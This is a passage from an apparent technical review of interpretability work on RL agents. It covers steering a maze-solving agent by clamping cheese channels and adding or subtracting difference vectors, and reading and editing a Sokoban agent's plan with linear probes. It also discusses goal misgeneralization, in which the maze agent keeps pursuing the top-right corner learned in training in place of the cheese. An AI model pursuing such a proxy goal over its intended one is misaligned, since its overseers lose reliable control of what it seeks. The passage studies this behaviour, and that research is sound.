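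Distance may also matter because an edited peak can spread only so far before the dense layers. Seven convolutions follow the edited layer, three on the 16×16 grid and four on an 8×8 grid, whose cells are twice as wide. Each convolution carries information one cell further, and the pooling step between the grids adds about one more 16×16 cell, so a peak can spread at most about 3 + 1 + 4×2 = 12 cells, or 19 squares. Channel 121 is strongly active only around the mouse. In a 25×25 maze, the top-left corner is 24 squares from the start, so a peak there can't reach the cells around the mouse before the dense layers. Information about real cheese starts at the image and passes through all 15 convolutions, which is enough to cross the whole maze. The dense layers could still combine the distant peak with the mouse's position, and in mazes up to 19×19 every square is within reach, so limited spread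 explains at most part of the effect of distance.

### Is +5.5 a signal the network would recognise?

The single clamp sets one activation in channel 55 to about nine times the channel's usual peak. One could object that the network never produces such a value, so the mouse may be responding to a disturbance that has little to do with how the network normally represents cheese.

The eleven-channel edit is the best evidence against this objection. It redirects the mouse better than the single clamp at +5.5 while using a value of +1.0. That is less than twice channel 55's usual peak, though the other ten channels' usual peaks may be higher or lower. The resampling tests, which used only values the network had produced, support the same conclusion.

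A single channel might also need a large value because, when only channel 55 is edited, the other ten channels still mark the real cheese, or nothing if there is none, and channel 55 has to make up for them. Comparing peaks also somewhat exaggerates the difference between the edit and natural activity, because natural activity covers a patch of cells. If the patch were four cells of 0.6, its total would be 2.4, and 5.5 would be a little over twice that.

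These replies make it likely that the large clamp works through the same mechanism as real cheese, but they don't show that the edited agent behaves like an agent that sees cheese at the target. A direct test would compare the move probabilities at every square with the clamp on to those with real cheese at the target. Mini and colleagues compare only how strongly each draws the mouse to the target. A similar question is more pressing for the agent trained on Heist, because *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* redirects it by adding the same constant to an entire channel.

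A smaller worry is that Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit on seed 0, which is one of their best-known examples and one of the 100 mazes in the evaluation. One maze in 100 can't distort the averages much, but a strength tuned on one maze may be a poor choice for others. By contrast, the more recent *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), which steers a trained gridworld agent between two routes to the same goal, fixes the layers to edit in advance and chooses the strength on validation data only.

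A fixed strength also stays the same however far the mouse is from the target. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) instead varies the edit for a group of robots. It keeps the robots' original policy frozen and uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy that chooses the edit for each robot at each moment, on the grounds that the useful edit depends on the current state of the robot, its surroundings and its team. In the maze, such a method might learn to apply a strong edit at junctions and none in corridors. But it would lose much of the appeal of the original edit, which requires no training.

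### Belief or desire

Mini and colleagues describe steering the network through its "internal motivational API". An API is the set of commands through which one program controls another, so the phrase implies that the edit changes what the agent wants. CatGoddess, a commenter on the project's write-up, asked why channel 55 should count as motivation when it could encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes the channel's activations, as it should if the channel encodes that belief.

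On this reading, the edit deceives the agent. It still wants cheese, and goes to the wrong place to get it.

Mini and colleagues replied that an edit counts as retargeting the agent's cheese-seeking motivation if it changes where the agent "thinks" the cheese is. By "motivation" they mean the part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a place that moves with the cheese when there is any. They argue that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually, and that it would be a mistake to keep looking for where the wanting "really" happens. They also suspect that different cheese channels start slightly different computations, each encouraging the agent to go to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

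That reply supports using the word "motivation" for the whole circuit, but it applies less to channel 55, one of the circuit's inputs. In the resampling tests, the mouse often ignored the location the cheese channels marked, so the information in those channels resembles a belief more than a desire.

CatGoddess accepted that motivation has to reduce to simple parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give control over a smarter agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would produce a class of behaviour such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". Even in the maze, marking a cell of channel 55 can only indicate that cheese is there, so an editor can't use the mark to make the mouse avoid a square or visit two squares in a given order. Mini and colleagues agreed that controlling an advanced AI this way probably isn't practical,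 and said they were more interested in how training produces such circuits.

To tell the two readings apart, an experimenter would have to change the value of the cheese without moving it. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* discusses a comparable experiment, in which rats learned to associate a lever with a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When the researchers later deprived the rats of salt, they went eagerly for the lever. The lever was still linked to salt, and only the value of salt had changed.

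The maze agent has no equivalent of salt hunger, but one could train an agent that has one. Suppose wall colour indicates whether cheese is worth +10 or −10. If a channel peaks at the cheese in both kinds of maze, and clamping it attracts the mouse in one and repels it in the other, the channel encodes where the cheese is. If it peaks only when cheese is worth +10, and clamping it attracts the mouse whatever the wall colour, "desire" is the better word. Mini and colleagues didn't run this test. Cheese was worth +10 in every maze their network trained on, so it didn't need to represent the cheese's location separately from the location of something worth having. For that network, whether a channel encodes the cheese's location or a desire for it may not have a definite answer.

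### Where the idea of retargeting comes from

Mini and colleagues described the single clamp as locally retargeting the agent's search. The phrase goes back to *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), a short post subtitled "Just Retarget The Search". It proposes a way to align an AI system with good enough interpretability tools:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
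2. Find the internal process with which the system searches for ways to achieve its goals.
3. Point that process directly at the concept.

The method assumes that the system has concepts matching the ones people care about, and that it contains a general-purpose search that can take different targets. If both assumptions hold, Wentworth argues, the method eliminates the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. Choosing the right target would remain difficult, and Wentworth thinks the method isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

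Commenters mostly disputed the second assumption. One argued that efficient systems depend on shortcuts specific to a single goal. For example, a strong chess program has a large table of solved endgames, which would become useless if someone retargeted the program to maximise its number of pawns instead of winning.

Another commenter argued that the shortcuts used in A*, a standard search algorithm, are highly specific to the setting and the goal. Wentworth answered with the example of a maze, where a search can use the straight-line distance between two points, ignoring walls, to decide which paths to try first. This shortcut works for any start and any destination. Wentworth expects many shortcuts to depend on the environment and not on the goal.

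The maze agent provides some evidence for both sides. Its ability to navigate corridors carries over to squares that never held cheese in training, as Wentworth's argument would predict. But the last layer's contributions to "up" and "right" look like shortcuts specific to the top-right corner, and they keep biasing the mouse toward that corner after the target has moved.

It's also unclear whether the maze agent searches at all. It computes each move in a single pass, and an attraction that spreads out from a peak, like the one in the corridor example, would be enough to explain a successful redirection. The clamp changes the input to whatever computation follows, so it works equally well whether that computation is a simple attraction or a search. Redirecting the mouse therefore isn't evidence for either.

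## Removing the cheese goal and strengthening the corner goal

A clamp gives the mouse a new goal, but the real cheese and the top-right corner still attract it. Mini and colleagues also tried to weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner with difference vectors, which don't require knowing what any single channel does.

### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on a maze with the mouse at the start square, once with the cheese in the image and once without. Each time they recorded all 32,768 activations at the layer that contains the cheese channels. The cheese vector is the first recording minus the second. They then subtracted this same vector from that layer's activations at every step of the game, wherever the mouse was.

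On the start square, the subtraction simply deletes the cheese, because with − (with − without) = without. The later layers receive exactly the numbers that a maze with no cheese would have produced. Once the mouse moves, the terms no longer have to cancel. Let D(x) be the difference that the cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is on square x. The edited activations are then

a′(x) = a_without(x) + D(x) − D(start)

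The edit is therefore equivalent to deleting the cheese only if the cheese makes the same difference wherever the mouse is.

The network's structure guarantees this only when the mouse and cheese are far apart. A pixel in the middle of the image affects a block of about 10×10 cells at this layer, so the mouse and cheese can influence the same cell only if they are within about 10 cells (16 squares) of each other. If the start square and the mouse's current square are both further from the cheese than that, D(x) equals D(start). At shorter distances, the network's non-linear steps can mix the effects of the mouse and cheese, and the subtraction then leaves a remainder. Most mazes are too small to keep the two that far apart, so we have to look at the agent's behaviour to see how much the remainder matters.

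In the first 100 mazes, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose substantially, while that of other moves, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of moving towards the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005. The edited mouse still navigates competently, but goes to the corner.

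Adding the vector did almost nothing. Mini and colleagues had first guessed that the vector held a general motivation to get cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. A median of 0.81 leaves little room for an increase, but the unedited mouse misses the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square, and those left plenty of room. Changing the vector's strength made no appreciable difference.

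### Hiding an object at one place

Peli Grietzer, one of the paper's authors, suggested that the vector changes whether the network detects cheese at one particular location. For example, channel 55 is about +0.6 on the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere, so the vector should be about 0.8 in the cheese's cell. Subtracting it gives −0.2, the same as in any cell without cheese. Adding it gives 1.4, which strengthens a signal that was already there. If the later layers mostly respond to whether the signal is present, the addition changes little.

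On this account, a cheese vector should work in a different maze if the cheese is at the same place in the image. Mini and colleagues subtracted the vector from seed 0 in seed 795, which has different walls and colours but the same cheese location, and the mouse ignored the cheese there too. In seed 3, the vector from seed 0 had no effect. Vectors often transferred when the two cheese locations were within two squares of each other horizontally and vertically. Two squares are only 1.28 cells, and the cheese's mark can cover several cells, so the subtraction still removes much of it. When the locations are further apart, the subtraction is in the wrong place to remove the mark, as it was in the corridor.

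The failure in seed 3 also helps address the worry that any large disturbance might stop the mouse from seeking cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this by adding random numbers about as large as the vector's entries, which made the mouse's moves incoherent. But random numbers are unlike anything the network produces, so it's not surprising that they did more damage. The vector from seed 0 is a fairer control because it comes from the network's own activations, and it was harmless in the wrong maze.

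The most direct test compares subtracting the vector with deleting the cheese from the image. The two gave nearly the same move probabilities throughout the maze in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Seed 7 is a 5×5 maze, so the mouse is never more than three cells from the cheese along either axis, and the remainder D(x) − D(start) could easily affect its moves. That may explain the difference, but a single maze can't establish it. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

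Turner, who supervised the project, repeated the subtraction on the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with smaller and larger cheese regions. Before seeing the results, Turner gave an 80% chance that it would work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on all of them except the network whose cheese never moved, which doesn't seek cheese anyway. The result for n = 2 was ambiguous because that network rarely seeks cheese. With n = 14, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese, and Turner suspects that a smaller coefficient would have been better. With n = 6, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in seed 0, so addition doesn't fail in all of these networks.

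The evidence that the edit hides the cheese is much better than the evidence that it reduces the mouse's wish for cheese. A change to a general wish should transfer to any maze, and strengthening the wish should have some effect in mazes where the mouse is reluctant to go to the cheese. If each vector covers cheese up to two squares away in each direction, an editor would need about 25 vectors to cover the 25×25 grid, and would have to know where the cheese is to pick the right one. This seriously limits the method as a way to remove a goal. It also weakens the analogy with the steering vectors in language models that Turner's group later studied, since a trait such as deceptiveness has no location to blank out.

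Two images that differ only in one cheese will give a difference vector specific to that cheese. Researchers who use difference vectors on acting agents now often average over many runs. For example, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a baseline for robot-control models that subtracts the average activations of failed runs from those of successful ones. *Policy Gradient Steering* builds its baselines from successful runs along two routes through a gridworld. Averaging dilutes features specific to one run, but if all the runs share the same layout, as in a fixed gridworld, the difference can still be specific to particular places.

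### A goal with no object on it

The corner goal is harder to remove than the cheese goal, because the corner contains no object to delete from the image. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a network from the same family on mazes without cheese. In one maze, the mouse moved up with more than 80% probability. This could have been a habit of going up, so they made a maze in which the mouse could go up but had to go left to get closer to the corner. It went left with 96% probability.

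They also considered whether the agent uses the corner as a stepping stone to the cheese. They put the mouse in the corner of a maze with the cheese to the left. The probability that it moved left was less than 10%, and its most likely move was down, at about 51%. These are single mazes chosen by hand, but they suggest that the agent treats the corner as a destination in its own right.

It isn't always the exact corner. In seed 0 the unedited mouse settles well below the top-right 5×5 region. Grietzer noticed that the pull is stronger in mazes where the mouse can get closer to the absolute top right, and Turner used this to build a second difference vector:

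1. Take a maze and make a copy with an extra corridor that leads up to the top-right corner.
2. Put the mouse on the start square in both versions, leave the cheese where it is, and run the network on each.
3. Subtract the activations for the original maze from those for the copy, at the same layer as before.
4. Add the result at every step while the mouse plays in the original maze.

The corridor has to connect to the rest of the maze. According to Turner, opening up an isolated square in the corner isn't enough.

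With the vector added, the mouse in seed 0 goes all the way to the corner, and over 100 mazes the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision square rises clearly. The effect is usually smaller in small mazes, and there is none in seed 1, a 3×3 maze. In seed 0, half the vector has a minor effect and the full vector a strong one. At five and ten times full strength, the main change is that the mouse goes up when it's in the rightmost column. At twenty times, the mouse becomes much more likely to go down or left, so the edit is no longer useful.

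Subtracting the vector doesn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. This is the opposite of the cheese result, where only subtraction worked. Turner found both asymmetries baffling.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, unless it's already as low as it can go. A reader of Turner's write-up proposed a simpler explanation. The two images differ by a corridor, so the vector may represent an open path near the corner. Adding it would make the network respond as if there were such a path. Subtracting it would change nothing, because the original maze has no such path to remove.

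The same explanation covers the cheese vector. Mini and colleagues tested it in mazes that had cheese, so there was a signal to remove but little to add. They tested the top-right vector in mazes without the extra corridor, where there was nothing to remove. If the test mazes were swapped, adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector should be the edits that work. On the start square, this follows from the algebra. Subtracting the top-right vector in the maze with the corridor gives exactly the activations of the original maze, in which the mouse is less drawn to the corner. Likewise, adding the cheese vector to a maze from which the cheese has been removed restores the activations with cheese. An edit that fails in one direction may therefore only be redundant in the maze tested. However, adding the cheese vector did help in the n = 6 network, so the later layers don't simply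 respond to a mark as present or absent.

Turner's transfer results also fit the idea that the vector marks a path at a particular place on the grid. The vector from seed 0 sent the mouse to the corner in seed 2, and in seed 28 it pushed the mouse up and then right, though not quite into the corner. It transfers better than the cheese vector, but the corner of the grid stays in the same place from maze to maze, while the cheese moves. In the most telling case, which Turner lists as odd behaviour, the vector from seed 1 attracted the mouse to the middle of seed 60, a much larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the grid, so the top right of seed 1 is near the centre of seed 60. The mouse should go there if the vector marks an opening at a certain place on the grid, but it should have gone to the top-right corner if the vector encoded a general goal of reaching that corner.

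Turner, Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and got both effects. They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere, but convolution makes this less surprising. At this depth, a change in one part of the image can alter only nearby cells, so the two vectors mostly alter different cells unless the cheese is close to the corner.

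Turner was hopeful about combining many such vectors. If each of n vectors could be strongly or weakly added, strongly or weakly subtracted, or left out, there would be 5ⁿ settings, or 25 for two vectors. In the 5×5 network, each vector worked either when added or when subtracted, but not both, in the mazes where the team tried it. Turning each of the two vectors on or off therefore gives four settings, plus some control over the strength of the corner's pull.

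### Channels that give a direction

The top-right vector strengthens the pull of the corner but doesn't show where that pull comes from. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines the pull at the other end of the network, in the last convolutional layer. The study compared two mazes that differ in the position of one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121's activations differed most between the two. Rotating the mazes gave eight versions, and in two of them the way to the cheese was up. The channel's activations added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in those two versions, and to at most 10.4 in the other six.

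Besides channels 121 and 73, several others seem to indicate a direction, such as channel 21 for down or left. But most of these interpretations are based on the same eight mazes, and the study checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

It then collected 25×25 mazes in which the mouse stood on the decision square and channel 121's total was above 30. In 1,000 of them the cheese was in the top-right 5×5 region, as in training, and in the other 1,000 it was elsewhere.

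| What the mouse did | Cheese in the top-right 5×5 | Cheese elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went up, towards the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Went up, towards the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Didn't go up, though the cheese was that way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Didn't go up, though the corner was that way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse goes up in at least 95% of cases in both columns. In training, going up when this total was high nearly always led to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, it led to the corner almost twice as often as to the cheese. Some of that imbalance would arise whatever the channel encoded, since the corner is above almost every square and the cheese may be below. According to the study, the two groups also aren't fully comparable, because decision squares in the training-like mazes tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner. Still, the study finds that the further the cheese is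 from the corner, the less often the cheese lies in that direction when the total is high.

Setting channel 121 to zero made the mouse better at reaching cheese in the bottom-right corner. The edited mouse found the cheese in 15.7% of those mazes where the original had failed, and missed it in 3.5% where the original had succeeded. However, the study chose a cheese location where going up rarely helps. If the cheese were at the top of the maze, the same edit would presumably make the mouse worse at reaching it.

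The direction is also not confined to a few channels. Setting 16 of the most important channels to zero in one maze changed the move probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The test is imperfect because some channels are never near zero in normal play.

The study proposes that many such components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the final layers add up the pushes. The author's self-described wild guess at how this arose is that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn to go to the cheese, and stopped improving once it always reached the cheese in training. Training would not have removed the older tendency, because it almost never reduced the agent's reward in the training mazes.

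### Where a place can still be edited

In the middle layer, the position of a peak on the activation grid shows where the cheese is, regardless of where the mouse is. One fixed edit can therefore work for a whole game, and the later layers compute which way to move from each square. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 has high values only around the mouse, and their sum favours a particular move. The grid still lines up with the board, but the position of a peak no longer shows where the goal is.

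Raising channel 121 at the last layer could push the mouse up. But to get the mouse to a chosen square this way, an editor would have to find the route and change the edit at every turn. This would control the mouse directly rather than retarget it, because it would use none of the agent's own ability to navigate.

Difference vectors should have the same problem. Suppose an editor computes a cheese vector at the last layer, with the mouse on the start square and the cheese somewhere above it. Much of the vector would favour moving up. Subtracting it for the rest of the game would discourage moves up even after the mouse had turned a corner and needed to go left to reach the cheese. In the earlier formula, D(x) would depend heavily on x, and the remainder could be as large as the effect the editor was trying to remove.

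The network therefore converts the goal's place into a direction somewhere in the seven convolutions between the two layers, but the experiments don't show where. Turner chose the halfway layer by subtracting the cheese vector at every available layer and keeping the one that looked interesting. That is a reasonable way to find a good layer to edit, but a poor way to learn where editing stops working. Because convolutions are local, edits at earlier layers should probably work too, if they change everything that the network passes forward. The effects of mouse and cheese overlap less there, and deleting the cheese's pixels from the image itself removes it completely.

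The corner goal fits this scheme less well than the cheese goal. An editor can remove the cheese's mark at the halfway layer, but researchers found no comparable mark for the corner, and the top-right vector probably works by imitating an opening in the walls. The preference for the corner may lie mainly in the weights that process the walls, in which case subtracting one maze's activations can't remove it. The preference does appear in the last layer's activations, but it shares channel 121 with the route to the cheese, so setting that channel to zero weakens both.

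## Reading and rewriting a Sokoban agent's plan with linear probes

Researchers found representations of the cheese's location and the next move in the maze agent, but none of the route to the cheese. Agents trained on Sokoban do represent a route, square by square, and researchers have edited it during play.

### Pushes that can't be undone

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and must get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves.

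Because the player can't pull boxes, a single push can make a level unsolvable. To push a box left, the player must stand on its right. A box in a corner, with walls above it and to its left, can never move again, because the walls stop it from moving up or left, and the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it down or right. Unless that corner is a target, the level is then unsolvable. The player can still push a box along a straight wall, but can't get behind it to push it away from the wall.

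Pushing a box onto a target can also be a mistake. Suppose a target lies at the mouth of a narrow corridor, with a box right next to it, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but permanently shuts the player out of the corridor. The player should push the near box aside first, and the only reason to do so is the box and target at the far end.

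### Three layers, three times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to see whether a network could learn to plan without any built-in planning procedure. The version that Bush and colleagues studied chooses a move on an 8×8 board as follows:

1. A convolutional encoder turns the board into 32 grids of 8×8 activations.
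2. Three ConvLSTM layers process these grids in order. Each layer has a memory, the cell state, which also consists of 32 grids of 8×8. At every cell, the layer keeps some fraction of the old memory and adds something new, and convolutions determine both amounts.
3. The network runs the three layers twice more with the same weights, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom layer each time.
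4. Dense layers turn the top layer's last output into a score for each move.

Each move therefore takes nine layers of computation, and the cell states carry over to the next move. This agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen in training.

Guez and colleagues suspected that such networks plan, partly because they perform better with extra time to compute. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the agents only more computation on an unchanged board. The agents then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a recurrent network without convolutions didn't improve.

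Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, replicated this with their own DRC, which gained 4.7% from six extra steps. In levels that it solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves, although every step costs reward. Making it stand still for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. According to the accompanying post, *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the network uses the circles to work out a plan.

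A network could also benefit from extra time without planning, for instance if its rules of thumb took several rounds to settle. Finding out whether it forms a plan therefore requires examining its internal activations.

### Two questions about every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a convolutional network would store a plan as facts about individual squares, and defined two such facts. Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or "never", meaning the event won't happen in the rest of the game.

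If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right, the box's square and the next one both have the push direction "right". The square where the box ends up is labelled "never", unless the agent later pushes a box off it. After the first push, the box's original square changes to "never" too. The labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could only fill them in after a game had ended.

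They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the cell state. For each square, the probe takes the 32 activations g at the matching cell and calculates a score w_k·g for each of the five classes k, where w_k is a vector of 32 learned weights. It predicts the class with the highest score. The probe has 5 × 32 = 160 weights and uses the same ones for every square of the board.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right for roughly 80% of squares on the first question and 90% on the second. Bush and colleagues therefore report the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five classes, which gives the rare directions as much weight as "never". For comparison, they trained probes of the same kind directly on the board.

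| Input to the probe | Agent approach: one cell | Agent approach: 3×3 patch | Box push: one cell | Box push: 3×3 patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The board itself | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

### Why one cell is nearly enough

A probe that reads the board itself improves by 0.24 and 0.27 when it also reads the eight surrounding squares. A single square shows only its own contents, such as a wall or a box, while its neighbours give some idea of where a box could go. For a probe on the network's activations, the same eight neighbours add only 0.01 to 0.08, because the network has already combined information from across the board and put the result for each square in the matching cell.

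A handful of aligned channels would be enough to produce this result, because the probe can give misaligned channels weights near zero. The result therefore doesn't show that all 32 channels line up with the board. The small gain from the patch may also have a simpler explanation, since planned routes are continuous and the arrow on one square helps predict the arrow on the next.

Because the probe's weights are the same for every square, an editor needs only five vectors for each question, not five for every square.

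Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's whole cell state (2,048 activations) to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes have 64 times as many weights as the one-cell probes but did only slightly better than probes on the board. So the plan seems to be a map with arrows, which doesn't directly give the order of the moves. However, these linear probes would miss a list that the network stored non-linearly.

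When the agent stood still for five steps, the one-cell probes' predictions grew more accurate from round to round. In levels like the corridor above, the agent solved at least half without extra steps if the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to solve that many if it was 14 squares long. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the predicted path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reaches the entrance, the plan for the near box changes and the agent pushes that box aside.

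### Closing the short route

Bush and colleagues then edited the map to see whether the agent would follow the altered version. They built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent can take either route to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route, which earns more under the training discount of 0.97 per step. The +10 for solving a level is worth about 26% less if the agent finishes ten steps later.

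The edit adds a probe's own weight vector to the 32 activations at a chosen cell:

g′ = g + w_k

In the walking levels, it has two parts:

1. At every step, add the vector for "never" at every square of the short route.
2. At the first square of the long route, add the vector for the direction from which the agent would enter it. Stop once the agent has stepped there.

In the box levels, the researchers instead use the box-push vectors and put the direction on the box's starting square. The network works out the rest of the long route itself. An edit counts as a success only if the agent takes the long route and still solves the level.

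Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, for 200 levels per type. They repeated the test with five separately trained probes and with five untrained probes whose random vectors they scaled to about the same length. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
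| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 (±0.5) | 33.7 (±32.7) | 56.2 (±1.4) | 31.5 (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (±1.9) | 29.8 (±36.8) | 72.7 (±1.1) | 30.9 (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (±0.0) | 27.8 (±37.9) | 80.6 (±2.4) | 4.1 (±5.4) |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Their success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9%. Since a success rate can't be negative, at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes, so anything that disturbs the activations along the short one may be enough to send the agent down the other.

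The trained vectors beat the random ones in every column, but the margins vary widely. For the box's route, the margin is 25 percentage points at layer 1 and 77 at layer 3. The layer 1 result alone would be modest evidence that the agent uses the box arrows, and the layer 3 result is strong evidence. The trained probes' success rates also vary by at most a few points where those of the random probes vary by tens, which adds some support. However, the 200 levels come from only 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

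Multiplying the vectors by too small a factor changes little, and too large a factor pushes the activations outside the range the network normally produces. Marking two or three squares of the long route instead of one helped when the vectors were weak and hurt when they were strong. Leaving out the "never" part made the edits less effective, much more so for the agent's route than for the box's. Bush and colleagues infer that the network plans its walking mainly by avoiding squares, and its pushes more by extending arrows.

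### The best layer to read isn't always the best to write

The box probe is most accurate at layer 2, scoring 0.93 against 0.87 at layer 3, but edits to the box's route work best at layer 3. The mismatch is greater in a larger DRC with nine layers and one round per move, where box probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6 but edits worked much better at layer 6. The researchers suggest that several layers hold the plan accurately, but only one of them changes it in a way that affects the agent.

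They found something similar in a Sokoban agent with no memory, a network of 24 residual blocks. Its probes improved over the first ten blocks or more, but both types of edit already worked very well at the first block. Early edits may work well because all the later blocks build on them, whereas a late block may accurately represent a decision that the network has already acted on.

### Edits that rescue a level

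Helping the agent do something it otherwise can't is a stronger test than steering it onto a worse route, so Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels of the corridor type. Without extra time, the agent solved none of them, because it always pushed the near box onto the near target. When it stood still for a few steps, it solved the vast majority.

The researchers tried to replace the extra time with an edit. One version writes an arrow at the corridor's entrance for the agent to step in, as if the network had already traced the path back from the far end. The other writes an arrow on the near box to push it out of the way. Both let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but their success depended on the layer. At layer 2, the entrance arrow was highly successful, while the box arrow did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the entrance arrow.

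This suggests that the network checks for conflicts between its planned routes at layer 2 or just after it. An arrow through the entrance conflicts with a box parked there, and before that check the network can still change its plan for the box. By layer 3, the check is over, and an editor has to change the box's arrow directly.

### The same idea on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues, working at about the same time, adapted the layout of their 2024 probes from Bush and colleagues. Their DRC plays on the 10×10 board, and their probes for the agent's and boxes' directions use 192 activations per square, taken from the cell and hidden states of all three layers. They tested edits at 24,000 points in hard levels from a standard collection, where the agent usually has more to consider than a choice between two routes.

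Adding a fixed vector wasn't enough there. Adding w raises the probe's score for the class by w·w, however high it already was. They instead raised the score to a chosen value α by the smallest possible change:

h′ = h + p·max(0, α − p·h) / (p·p)

where h is the activations and p the probe's vector. Suppose p·p is 4 and α is 30. If the score is 10, the edit adds five times p, and if it is 28, it adds half of p. If the score is above 30 already, the edit adds nothing. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the other classes to zero.

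An edit succeeds if it changes the agent's action as intended. The "average" column counts each of the three alternative directions separately. The "best case" column counts a success if at least one of the three works, because some of them would push the box to a place where it can no longer reach a target, and the agent often doesn't follow those edits.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score of the probe | Success of edits, average | Success of edits, best case |
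| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move at a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive the next box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Here box edits work much better than agent edits, the reverse of what Bush and colleagues found. A difference between the levels could explain this. In the two-route walking levels, the agent has no box to push until it has chosen a route, so its own arrows determine where it goes. In hard levels, it mostly walks to get into position for the next push. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) note that the channels for the agent's movement affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and that their test also included moves where it was. The success rates of 98.8% and 20.7% therefore mostly measure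 different things.

In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box arrows to guide the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed them, but when the editing stopped it found a shorter route and took it. Although the DRC has a memory, it keeps revising its plan to fit the boxes and targets still visible on the board. Edits lasted better when nothing favoured another plan. In a level with two equally long paths, the unedited agent took three steps right, came back and went left, but editing only the first step could make it commit to either side.

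### The route changed and the target didn't

Clamping a cheese channel in the maze gave the mouse a new destination, whereas the edits by Bush and colleagues changed only the route. The boxes still had to end up on the same four targets, and a run in which they didn't counted as a failure. The edits discouraged one route and encouraged another, relying on the agent's existing tendency to solve the level. This is evidence that the arrows cause the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't locate whatever makes the agent push boxes onto targets, or show that anyone could change it.

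Of the four probes, the one for the next target comes closest to editing a goal, but it is the weakest for both reading and writing. This may be because the network has no separate record of which target comes next. If its plan is a set of arrows, a box's target is the square where its arrows end. Changing the target would then require redrawing the route, and the network would have to use the new route. Even if the edit had worked, it would only have changed the order in which the agent fills the targets, since a solved level needs a box on all four targets. The counterpart of the maze clamp would be to mark an empty floor square as a target inside the network and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

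## Path channels and the kernels that extend a Sokoban plan

Linear probes can show that a Sokoban agent has a plan and that the plan guides its moves, but they don't show how the network builds the plan. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the individual channels of a DRC and the kernels that connect them. They trained this DRC for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels, separately from the agent used in the probe experiments on two-route levels.

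### A simpler network that fills in dead ends

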